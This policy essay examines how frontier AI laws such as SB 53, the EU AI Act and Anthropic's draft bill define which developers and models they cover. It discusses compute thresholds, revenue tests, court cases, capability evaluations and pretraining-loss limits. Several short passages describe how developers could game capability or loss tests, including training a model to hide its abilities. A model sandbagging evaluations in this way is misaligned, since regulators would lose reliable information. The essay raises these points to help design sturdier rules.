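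Anthropic replies that a startup could hardly meet the size test. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. Both claims should therefore be checked against the framework's size test, as long as the draft's sponsors keep it.

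### Who the size test would reach

A threshold of 10^25 on its own would cover startups. A training run of that size costs roughly $7 million to $10 million if chips rent for $1.80 an hour, and many young companies can raise that much. Sacks's objection would be a good one against a law that used only that threshold. It also applies fairly well to the systemic-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, which have no exemption for small companies.

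The objection mostly fails once the size test is added. A startup with $20 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt whether it trained a model with 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The November remarks, as EconoTimes reports them, address the compute figure but not the revenue or spending conditions.

Sacks's estimate of a hundredfold gap also looks doubtful. Four days after he gave it, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so some models at or near the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Other companies may well train with 10^27, but a threshold set just below that figure would miss the efficient models that a lower one is meant to catch.

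Sacks has a better argument about what will happen "eventually". If the price of computation keeps halving about every two years, a run of 10^25 operations will cost around $1 million or less in seven years. Nearly any company that trains general-purpose models could then exceed the compute threshold, and only the size test would keep companies outside the law. The June text doesn't index the research figure to inflation. A startup that spends $100 million on research this year and doubles its budget annually would be spending $1.6 billion four years from now.

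The framework doesn't define "AI-derived revenue", so that term could also be read broadly. If a business software company added an AI assistant to a product that already earns $3 billion a year, all of that revenue or almost none of it could count as AI-derived, depending on the accounting. A broad reading would cover many established companies once training became cheap. That might justify part of what Sacks says about Silicon Valley, but those companies would not be startups. A drafter could limit the problem by counting only revenue from selling access to models the company trained.

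Anthropic's reply is also a little too strong, because well-funded laboratories could meet the spending test while they are still young and have few customers. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has raised enough money to spend $1 billion in a year. Even if such a company is called a startup, there is little safety reason to exempt it for not yet selling anything if it trains one of the most capable models in the world. Covering such companies is the main advantage of this clause over SB 53's revenue test.

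For now the group is small. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The list contains no small companies, though it is probably too short, since Amazon and Microsoft also train their own large models and can easily spend $1 billion on research.

A size test also weakens the simplest form of the regulatory capture accusation, because Anthropic would be imposing costs on itself that its smallest competitors would avoid. A company just above the line could more reasonably complain that compliance would take a larger share of its budget than of a bigger competitor's. If independent evaluations, security tests and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one. Lighter duties for companies that have just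 crossed the line would reduce that difference.

The clause has a gap that neither side has emphasized. Suppose a laboratory with little revenue and a research budget of $400 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. California treats it as a frontier developer, which must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it would have no duties under Anthropic's test. The gap matters mainly because the leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim mainly criticizes other parts of the draft, such as its lack of standards for evaluators. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise the wording on state law.

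If Congress replaces the state laws, it could avoid this gap by keeping their lighter tier. The federal law would then apply lighter duties to every developer above 10^26 and heavier duties to large developers from 10^25.

### When only a few companies bear the burden

A law with a company-size test can treat two developers differently even if their models are identical. If developing or releasing a model counts as speech, which courts haven't settled, the law would single out some speakers. This problem is separate from content neutrality, because a government can burden a few speakers regardless of what they say.

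The leading case is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune company paid about two-thirds of the total. The US Supreme Court struck down the tax even though nobody proved that the legislature meant to punish the newspaper, partly because a government that can tax the press separately can use the threat of higher taxes to influence what it prints. The Court also objected to the exemption, because a tax that fell on so few publishers began to resemble "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers" more than help for small ones.

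Arkansas lost a similar case four years later. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the state charged sales tax on general-interest magazines but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. Only a few magazines paid the tax. The Court's strongest objection was that officials had to examine a magazine's content to know whether to tax it. Arkansas said it wanted to encourage new publications, but the Court replied that a rich trade journal was exempt while a struggling general magazine was not.

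A challenger to SB 53's heavier tier, or to Anthropic's clause, would first point out how few companies it covers. Minnesota's tax fell on 11 publishers, and a law with a $500 million revenue test might at first apply to even fewer AI companies. Like the tax, such a law would burden only large companies and exempt smaller ones.

The state's best reply is *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the companies argued that the law singled them out as Minnesota had singled out large newspapers. The Court disagreed and applied intermediate scrutiny. It held that a government may treat one group of speakers differently if some special characteristic of that group justifies the difference. Cable companies controlled the wire into each subscriber's home and could shut broadcasters out, which newspapers could not do. After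 further proceedings, the Court upheld the rules in 1997 by five votes to four.

In the TikTok case, the Court applied the same reasoning to a law that named a single company. It found that the risk of a foreign adversary collecting users' data justified treating the app differently. A law is therefore not unconstitutional merely because it affects few companies, if the government has a reason for singling them out that is unrelated to their speech.

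A state has a better reason to single out large AI developers in a safety law than Minnesota had for its tax. Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general. A state worried about models that escape control or help attackers has to regulate AI developers specifically, and it can plausibly argue that those with the most resources build the most capable systems.

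Part of *Turner* is less helpful to the state, though, because the Court stressed that the cable rules applied to almost every cable system in the country and not to "just a select few". SB 53's two tiers help the state on this point, since every developer above 10^26 operations has some duties and the revenue test only determines how many. Neither Anthropic's clause nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample has a lower tier, so the whole burden would fall on the largest companies.

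The special characteristic must also match the test that the legislature chooses. Training compute is a rough sign of what a model can do, and revenue is a weaker one. SB 53's revenue test exempts a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors while covering a less ambitious company with more customers. A challenger could compare this with the rich trade journals that Arkansas left untaxed. The state could answer that companies with more revenue usually have more users, so a failure would affect more people, and that they can better afford to comply. The safety argument should carry more weight, since the Court was not persuaded by Minnesota's claim that it was helping small newspapers. Adding research spending as an alternative to revenue would tie the test more closely to the danger and weaken the comparison with Arkansas.

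The cases also matter less for some duties than for others. A requirement to guard model weights or screen employees regulates conduct, so a court would probably not treat it as a burden on speech, whatever size of company it applied to. A requirement to publish risk assessments is more open to legal challenge, and a power to block releases is even more so if releasing a model is speech.

A court would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a disclosure law like SB 53, and the law would have a good chance of surviving. Its chances would be worse if legislators had said they chose the revenue figure to reach a particular company whose chatbot they considered politically biased. A court could then conclude that the state was using company size to punish a viewpoint, even though the scope clause mentions only operations and revenue.

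## Giving someone the power to move the threshold

Compute thresholds and revenue tests both go out of date, so a drafter has to decide who may change the figures and in which direction. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a good reason to lower the compute threshold. But developers also keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year, and that is a good reason to raise it.

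The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2025. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 by 2028 to keep covering every model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2025. To cover about as many new models in 2028 as in 2025, it would probably have to raise the threshold to between 10^26 and 10^27, more than 200 times the lower figure.

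### How many models a fixed threshold covers

The second estimate comes from Kumar and Manning (2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that developers will have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. These totals include models from earlier years, and each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

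Kumar and Manning assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training runs. They gave the forecast three times as much weight. They also assumed that 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, would go to training models that developers release. The rest would go to serving users, running experiments and other work.

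Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes using Epoch AI's records from 2017 to 2023. About 90% of each year's training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of that year's largest, and most of the rest went to models ten to a hundred times smaller. They filled each size group with randomly chosen models until its compute ran out, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate and the share of compute that went to the largest model.

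The method's ranges contained all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because Kumar and Manning built the method partly from data for those years. The result for 2024 is somewhat better evidence. Using only the size of that year's largest model, the method gave a median estimate of 23 models above 10^25 operations by the end of the year, and Epoch counted 24.

A given law wouldn't cover all of these models. Some developers release models only in China, for example, and image generators might not count as general-purpose. On the other hand, Epoch's records leave out many less prominent models, and the forecast doesn't include modified versions.

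In April 2025, Epoch estimated that about 30 public models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few were above 10^26, which roughly fits the forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of that year. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 and 12 to 38 above 10^26, with medians of 77 and 24.

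The accuracy of the 2026 forecast is hard to judge because developers rarely publish their compute totals. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders usually guess too high, which suggests that the number of models above 10^26 may be lower than outside estimates imply. If the same is true of other leading developers, the number could be near the bottom of the forecast range or below it. The estimate of how many models exceed 10^25 is probably more reliable. Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's early Opus 4 models, for instance, moved them below the American threshold but left them well above the European one.

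The forecast also depends on developers dividing compute among large and small models as they did before 2024. If they now use more of it for experiments and less for their largest training runs, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests, fewer models than forecast will cross a high threshold, even if total compute grows as expected.

Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of covered models could overwhelm regulators and burden too many developers. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and reduce the duties for less risky models, or cover fewer models. The number of companies affected will grow more slowly than the number of models, though, because one company can release several covered models a year.

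### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A law can also set its threshold relative to the largest model trained so far, which Kumar and Manning call a "frontier-connected" threshold. For example, a regulator could identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, then cover every model trained in the next three months that is at least a tenth as large.

They expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. The figure of 165 models above 10^25 is a running total, so the two aren't directly comparable. The next table gives approximate numbers of new models per year. For the fixed thresholds, each entry is that year's median total minus the previous year's.

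| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

A simplified version of their method explains why the last column hardly changes:

number of models covered = 0.9 / (s × a)

Here 0.9 is the share of training compute that goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, s is the share that goes to the largest model alone, and a is the average size of the covered models as a fraction of the largest. Total compute doesn't affect the number of models covered, because if every training run grows tenfold, the threshold does too. If the largest model takes 16% of the compute, about the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, and the covered models average 40% of its size, the law covers about 14 models.

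That number would still change if the industry became more or less concentrated. If many companies were training models of similar size, so that the largest model used only 5% of the compute, the formula would give 45. If the largest model used half, the formula would give 4 or 5.

The disadvantage of this approach is that the threshold rises regardless of which capabilities are dangerous. Suppose the largest training run took 10^27 operations and the law covers models within a factor of ten of that, so the threshold is 10^26. Kumar and Manning cite research showing that the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The table assumes fourfold growth and, as before, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

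| | Largest run | Threshold | Compute needed to match the original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

After two years, a developer could match the original model with less than 1% of the compute that would bring it under the law. If the original model could help someone make a biological weapon, the new one could too, but its developer would have no duties under the law. A relative threshold is therefore better suited to a law meant to inform the government about the most advanced models than to one meant to control a known danger. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from how close a model is to the frontier.

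Even for the most advanced models, the largest training run may be a poor reference point. If one company trains a model with 10^27 operations and another builds an equally capable one with 9 × 10^25, the second model falls below the threshold. The threshold also can't fall, because it depends on the largest run to date. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, but if GPT-4.5 had been the largest run, it would still have set the threshold after GPT-5 was released. A drafter could reduce this problem by using the largest run of the past year.

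The regulator also has to know how large that run was. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four, which would throw the threshold off by the same factor. The law could require leading developers to report their totals confidentially, but anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten to find the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold would conceal the exact total, and developers could still tell whether the law applied to them.

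### Who can change the figure

A legislature that doesn't want the threshold to follow a formula can either let an official change it or keep that power for itself. The EU and California made different choices from each other, and California lawmakers considered two other arrangements first.

| Law | Who can change the compute figure | How | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block | Not as of July 2026 |
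| SB 53 as enacted | California Legislature | A new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | No. The first advice is due by January 1, 2027 |
| SB 53 before September 2025 | Attorney General | Regulation | No. Legislators removed the power before passing the bill |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Regulation | No. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill |

A delegated act is a binding measure the Commission uses to fill in or amend the less essential parts of an EU law. To change the 10^25 figure, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states and send its decision to the Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. Either can then stop the change by objecting within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time.

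The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art and gives two examples of developments that might require a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, while hardware efficiency is a reason to raise it, because cheaper large training runs mean more models cross it. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction, but the Act doesn't specify how to weigh these reasons against each other.

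SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). When Governor Newsom signed the bill, he presented this review as the way to keep the law responsive to new technology (Governor of California, 2025). But the threshold stays at 10^26 unless the legislature passes another bill and the governor signs it.

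An ordinary California bill takes effect on January 1 of the following year. If the department recommends a lower threshold on January 1, 2027, and the legislature agrees that year, the change would normally apply from January 1, 2028. During that year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by almost two-thirds if it halves every eight months. The legislature could act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

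SB 53 also directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development, which limits what it can recommend. An efficient model that matches the best available fits that description, so the department could recommend a lower threshold to cover it. A model with an older but still dangerous capability that has become cheap to develop doesn't fit as well. The legislature anticipated this problem in finding (n), which AGORA reproduces, but left it to future legislation.

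Before September 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The definition of a large developer then included the 10^26 figure, so the attorney general could probably have changed the compute threshold too. The committee lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Regulation could have been faster than legislation, though not immediate. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments for at least 45 days and send the final text for legal review. Regulation's main advantage is that the attorney general could have started at any time of year, without having to win a vote.

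The attorney general also enforces SB 53 in court, so the same office would have decided whom the law covered and then sued those who broke it. A company could reasonably object to this, even though the attorney general is an elected official. Leaving the decision to the legislature separates the two jobs, but the threshold stays the same if legislators ignore the department's advice.

SB 1047 would have avoided that conflict by having the Government Operations Agency set the compute thresholds for both original and fine-tuned models. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency had not adopted a regulation by January 1, 2027. Drafters who delegate this power should include a similar fallback, so that a late regulation doesn't leave the law without a threshold.

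President Biden's executive order had also allowed the Commerce Department to replace the 10^26 figure, but it had not done so by the time President Trump revoked the order. New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their own statutes, so a change in California would not affect them unless their legislatures copied it.

Any of these procedures could probably keep up with gains in algorithmic efficiency if the people in charge used them. Even if efficiency grows sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability takes more than a year to fall tenfold, and an ordinary California bill can take effect within that time. It is harder to get officials or legislators to agree on a new figure before an incident forces them to.

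One California bill would allow much faster adjustments, but to limits on computing use rather than to a threshold that sets the law's scope. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in December 2026, would limit how much of its computing power a leading laboratory could devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the limits every quarter.

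Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Covering a fixed number of laboratories would keep the regulator's workload predictable. But the sixth-fastest laboratory would be exempt no matter how dangerous its models were, and a company near the cutoff might not know whether the law applied to it until the state had ranked its competitors.

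### Making an adjustable threshold predictable

One of the main advantages of a compute threshold is that developers can tell before training whether the law will apply. If an agency can change the threshold at any time, they lose that certainty. A company might plan a run of 8 × 10^25 operations under a 10^26 threshold, then learn halfway through that the agency has lowered it to 5 × 10^25. Drafters can prevent this by applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months after the agency announces it.

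The law should also cover models that fall below the threshold when the agency raises it. If the threshold goes from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 may still have millions of users. Its developer could reasonably stop preparing new risk assessments, but the state would still want to hear about a serious incident. The simplest rule is that a model covered on release remains subject to incident reporting for as long as people use it.

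To make the agency more accountable, the legislature could let it set the threshold anywhere between, say, 10^25 and 10^27, but require a new law for anything outside that range. It could also require the agency to publish its reasons, including whether it was responding to better algorithms or to growth in the number of covered models. These rules would make it harder for officials to choose a threshold that targets or spares a particular company.

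Congress could not simply copy the EU's method of supervising the Commission. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel a decision by the executive branch. To reverse an agency's new threshold, Congress would have to pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president. Writing a range for the threshold into the original law would therefore be a more dependable check.

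A legislature could avoid giving anyone discretion by adjusting the threshold automatically. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts this way, raising them each year with inflation. Inflation adjustments work because governments publish accepted price indexes. No comparable index exists for algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of its growth rate differ widely. If the law fixed a schedule using one of those estimates, the threshold would depend on a very uncertain forecast.

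### Clauses that work in only one direction

An agency may also have less power than its statute seems to give it. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figures, but a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, which is roughly the price of 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have covered hardly any additional models, because most models between the two thresholds would have cost too little to qualify. The agency could have exempted models by raising the threshold, but it would have had little power to add efficient ones.

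The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has nearly the reverse problem. One of its criteria covers training with more than 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". If "or" has its ordinary meaning, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still meet this criterion after the commission raised the threshold to 10^27, because it would still exceed 10^26. On this reading, the commission could only extend coverage.

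In the proposal, the adjusted threshold is probably meant to replace the original. A clearer clause would read "10^26 operations until the commission sets a different figure, and then the figure it set most recently". It should also specify whether the commission can change any cost or revenue conditions attached to the threshold.

### Baseline duties for every developer

The size and direction of each adjustment would matter less if some duties applied to every developer. In November 2026, California published recommendations from a review that Governor Newsom had ordered after that summer's AI hacking incidents. According to the governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incident and prepare ways to shut their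 models down.

These proposals are not law. The governor presented them as a blueprint for state legislation, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). The governor's summary doesn't propose a new compute figure.

Baseline duties for every developer would cover the models that every threshold discussed so far misses, including an open model that a small laboratory trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. California would still have trouble enforcing its rules against a foreign laboratory that releases a model online but has no office or customers in the state. An American company with an efficient model, however, could no longer avoid all duties by staying below 10^26 operations.

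The cost would depend on which duties the legislature put in the baseline. Reporting serious incidents and making no false statements about safety would cost companies little until something went wrong. Independent testing at every stage could cost a startup more than it spent on training. If the legislature applied the whole list to every company, it would abandon its aim in SB 53 of sparing smaller companies. It would also need to define "AI company" in a way that left out ordinary businesses.

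The summary is consistent with a more limited approach. It refers to baseline standards for all developers and independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that the heavier duties could apply to fewer companies. The legislature would still need a threshold for those duties, but setting it wrong would matter less because the baseline standards would still apply to developers of models below it.

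Incident reporting would be an easy place to start. SB 53 already encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their less compute-intensive foundation models. Requiring these reports would cover efficient models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI without affecting any startup. Extending the requirement to all developers of general-purpose models would go further, but companies whose models caused no serious incidents would still have nothing to report.

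The proposed shutdown power also shouldn't depend on a compute threshold. Johnson reports that the state would use it when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. In an emergency, officials would not have time to determine how much compute the company had used or whether its teacher model's compute counted. The legislature could instead limit this power by requiring evidence of serious danger and a quick court review.

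The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is more cautious about scope. Its summary doesn't recommend a particular threshold or a baseline for every developer. Ziosi and colleagues list "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, obtain enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

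SB 53 has been described as a way to gather evidence for later policies. But most of the evidence for the Department of Technology's yearly review will come from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the department may never learn that the threshold is too high.

The state's incident statistics may not help much either. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of critical incidents. The department's first recommendations are due by the same date. The summary will be anonymized and will combine incidents, so the department may not be able to tell which models were involved or how much compute they took to train.

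The legislature could address this by requiring developers to report confidentially to the department the training compute of every general-purpose model above 10^25 operations, along with any serious incidents. Most developers that sell these models in the EU would already need the compute figure to comply with EU law. The department could then count how many models each possible threshold would cover and check whether models below the current threshold were involved in serious incidents.

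## Adding a capability test as a second way into coverage

A compute threshold sorts models by the number of operations used to train them, however often an agency adjusts it. A legislature can also let a regulator designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, so that the law covers models that meet either condition. The EU has such a rule, but California, New York and Illinois do not.

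### How the EU designates models

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model can become one with systemic risk in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Or the European Commission may decide that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

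- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
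- the number of registered end users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and sets no passing score. The Commission can therefore designate an efficient model mainly because of its benchmark results, but a developer can't predict whether it will. The last two criteria also work badly for open-weight models, because people who download a model don't have to register with its developer.

A provider whose model passes 10^25 training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must supply the evidence. For example, a company whose training run of 2 × 10^25 operations went badly could submit benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it after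 six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so any designation should eventually become public. The lack of a public designation proves little so far, because the Commission's powers to demand information and test models began only on August 2, 2026.

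This power could cover models like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which a compute threshold alone misses. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, well under half the EU threshold of 10^25, yet it scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which almost certainly exceeded the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.7, with a confidence interval from 141.8 to 147.6, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, with an interval that ended at 139.3.

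Even so, the Commission might have struggled to designate DeepSeek's model on capability alone. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GPT-5 had already scored 150 when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp. Annex XIII is therefore better suited to designating an efficient model at the frontier than one that has caught up to an older but still dangerous level of capability.

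### Tests for a named danger

A legislature worried about older capabilities could write the scope clause to cover any model that can, for instance, carry out a serious cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. They would make capability a key trigger for further safety measures.

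The Frontier Model Forum describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

Small trials of this kind can easily be inconclusive. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 36% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point difference runs from about −1 to 33 points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 in each group, the interval runs from about 7 to 25 points, which is still too wide to establish whether the model's effect exceeded a legal limit of 10 points.

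The legislature also has to decide where that limit should be. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a government first decide how much extra risk it can accept, then estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that level. American aviation regulators similarly require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues would use estimates of AI risk to inform the capability limit but not to determine it, because the estimates are still too unreliable.

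A developer can test a partly trained model, but later reinforcement learning may add the dangerous skill, so the result that counts comes near the end of training. The developer then has a reason to want a low score, because a high one would bring the model under the law. It could lower the score by using poor prompts, giving the model too few tools, or submitting a version that refuses dangerous requests. A tester needs access to a version without those refusals and has to try some fine-tuning, since a future user might fine-tune the model too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them.

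Few small developers could afford a large trial with human subjects. Paying 400 people $1,000 each for several days' work would alone cost $400,000, about 7% of what DeepSeek reported for the V3 training run. For a company that spent $40,000 fine-tuning an open model, that would be ten times the cost of training. Automated hacking tests are cheaper because the model attacks practice computers and software records the result. But they need a secure environment, and OpenAI's secure environment failed in July. A public testing institute could do this testing for small companies.

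### A general capability index

A regulator could get a first estimate of a model's capability with less work by using an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and tests on a common scale. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US government learn to measure frontier models with a metric of this kind. They would use the results to adjust rules on how companies divide their compute, but a law's scope clause could use the same number to help define which models it covers.

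An index helps cover efficient models because a given score stands for about the same capability however few operations the developer used in training. The legislature therefore doesn't have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. An outside group can also calculate the score of any model it can download or buy access to, as Epoch did for DeepSeek's models. A regulator could do the same without knowing how the developer trained the model.

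The main difficulty is that capability scores are imprecise. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If a law had covered models scoring at least 150, five more would have qualified by the end of 2025, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.93, would not have. Only one of the five, Gemini 3 Pro, had a confidence interval entirely above 150. Seven other models, including Opus 4.5, had intervals that included 150. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 13 points wide.

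Different versions of the index can also give the same model different scores. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.8 on Epoch's version and 149 on Anthropic's, so a threshold of 148 would cover it only under Anthropic's. Scores also depend on the amount of inference, and Epoch's labels record settings such as "high" or "32k thinking". A law would have to name one version of the index and a minimum amount of inference. It could also treat a score near the threshold as a reason for further testing instead of immediate coverage.

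Companies usually want high benchmark scores, which help them sell their models. A legal threshold would give a company near it a reason to want a low score. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of benchmarks, so a developer could report only those on which its model did worst. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the tests. Lifland and colleagues would include private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for. A company could still train its model to hide its abilities, but if the model hid them on public tests, the company would lose customers.

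Most developers already run many benchmarks before release, so the index would add little to a small company's costs. The index is less useful for catching models that are dangerous in only one narrow area. A model fine-tuned to design toxins could have a mediocre overall score, and most of the tests can't be run on a drug-design program like MegaSyn.

### Pretraining loss

Both kinds of test come late in a model's development. Pretraining loss is available earlier, before reinforcement learning begins. To calculate it, a developer runs the model over text that it kept out of training and records q, the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. For T tokens,

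loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln(q)

Perplexity is another way to express loss, calculated as e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the November 22 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on voluntary safety limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass the first limit until researchers had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

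The essay included results for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

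Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. A legislature that set a threshold based on loss might therefore have little time to adjust it.

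A better pretraining method lowers a model's loss even if training uses fewer operations, so loss directly reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an AI evaluation organization, who for this reason considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

Loss also takes very little compute to measure. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a test on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 running at half its peak speed can do in a little over an hour. A developer can use scaling laws to estimate the final loss before pretraining starts, and can repeat the test throughout the run.

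Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the values of −ln(q) adding up to 1,000 for each. If the first company's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,500, the losses are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second model appears to have passed 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit.

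Dividing by characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Each company now tests on its own code, so the companies would also need to use the same test text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could make a shared test set fairly easily.

They are more worried that developers will game a loss threshold. A developer can stay outside it by making its model predict badly on the test, without making the model much less useful. Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite.

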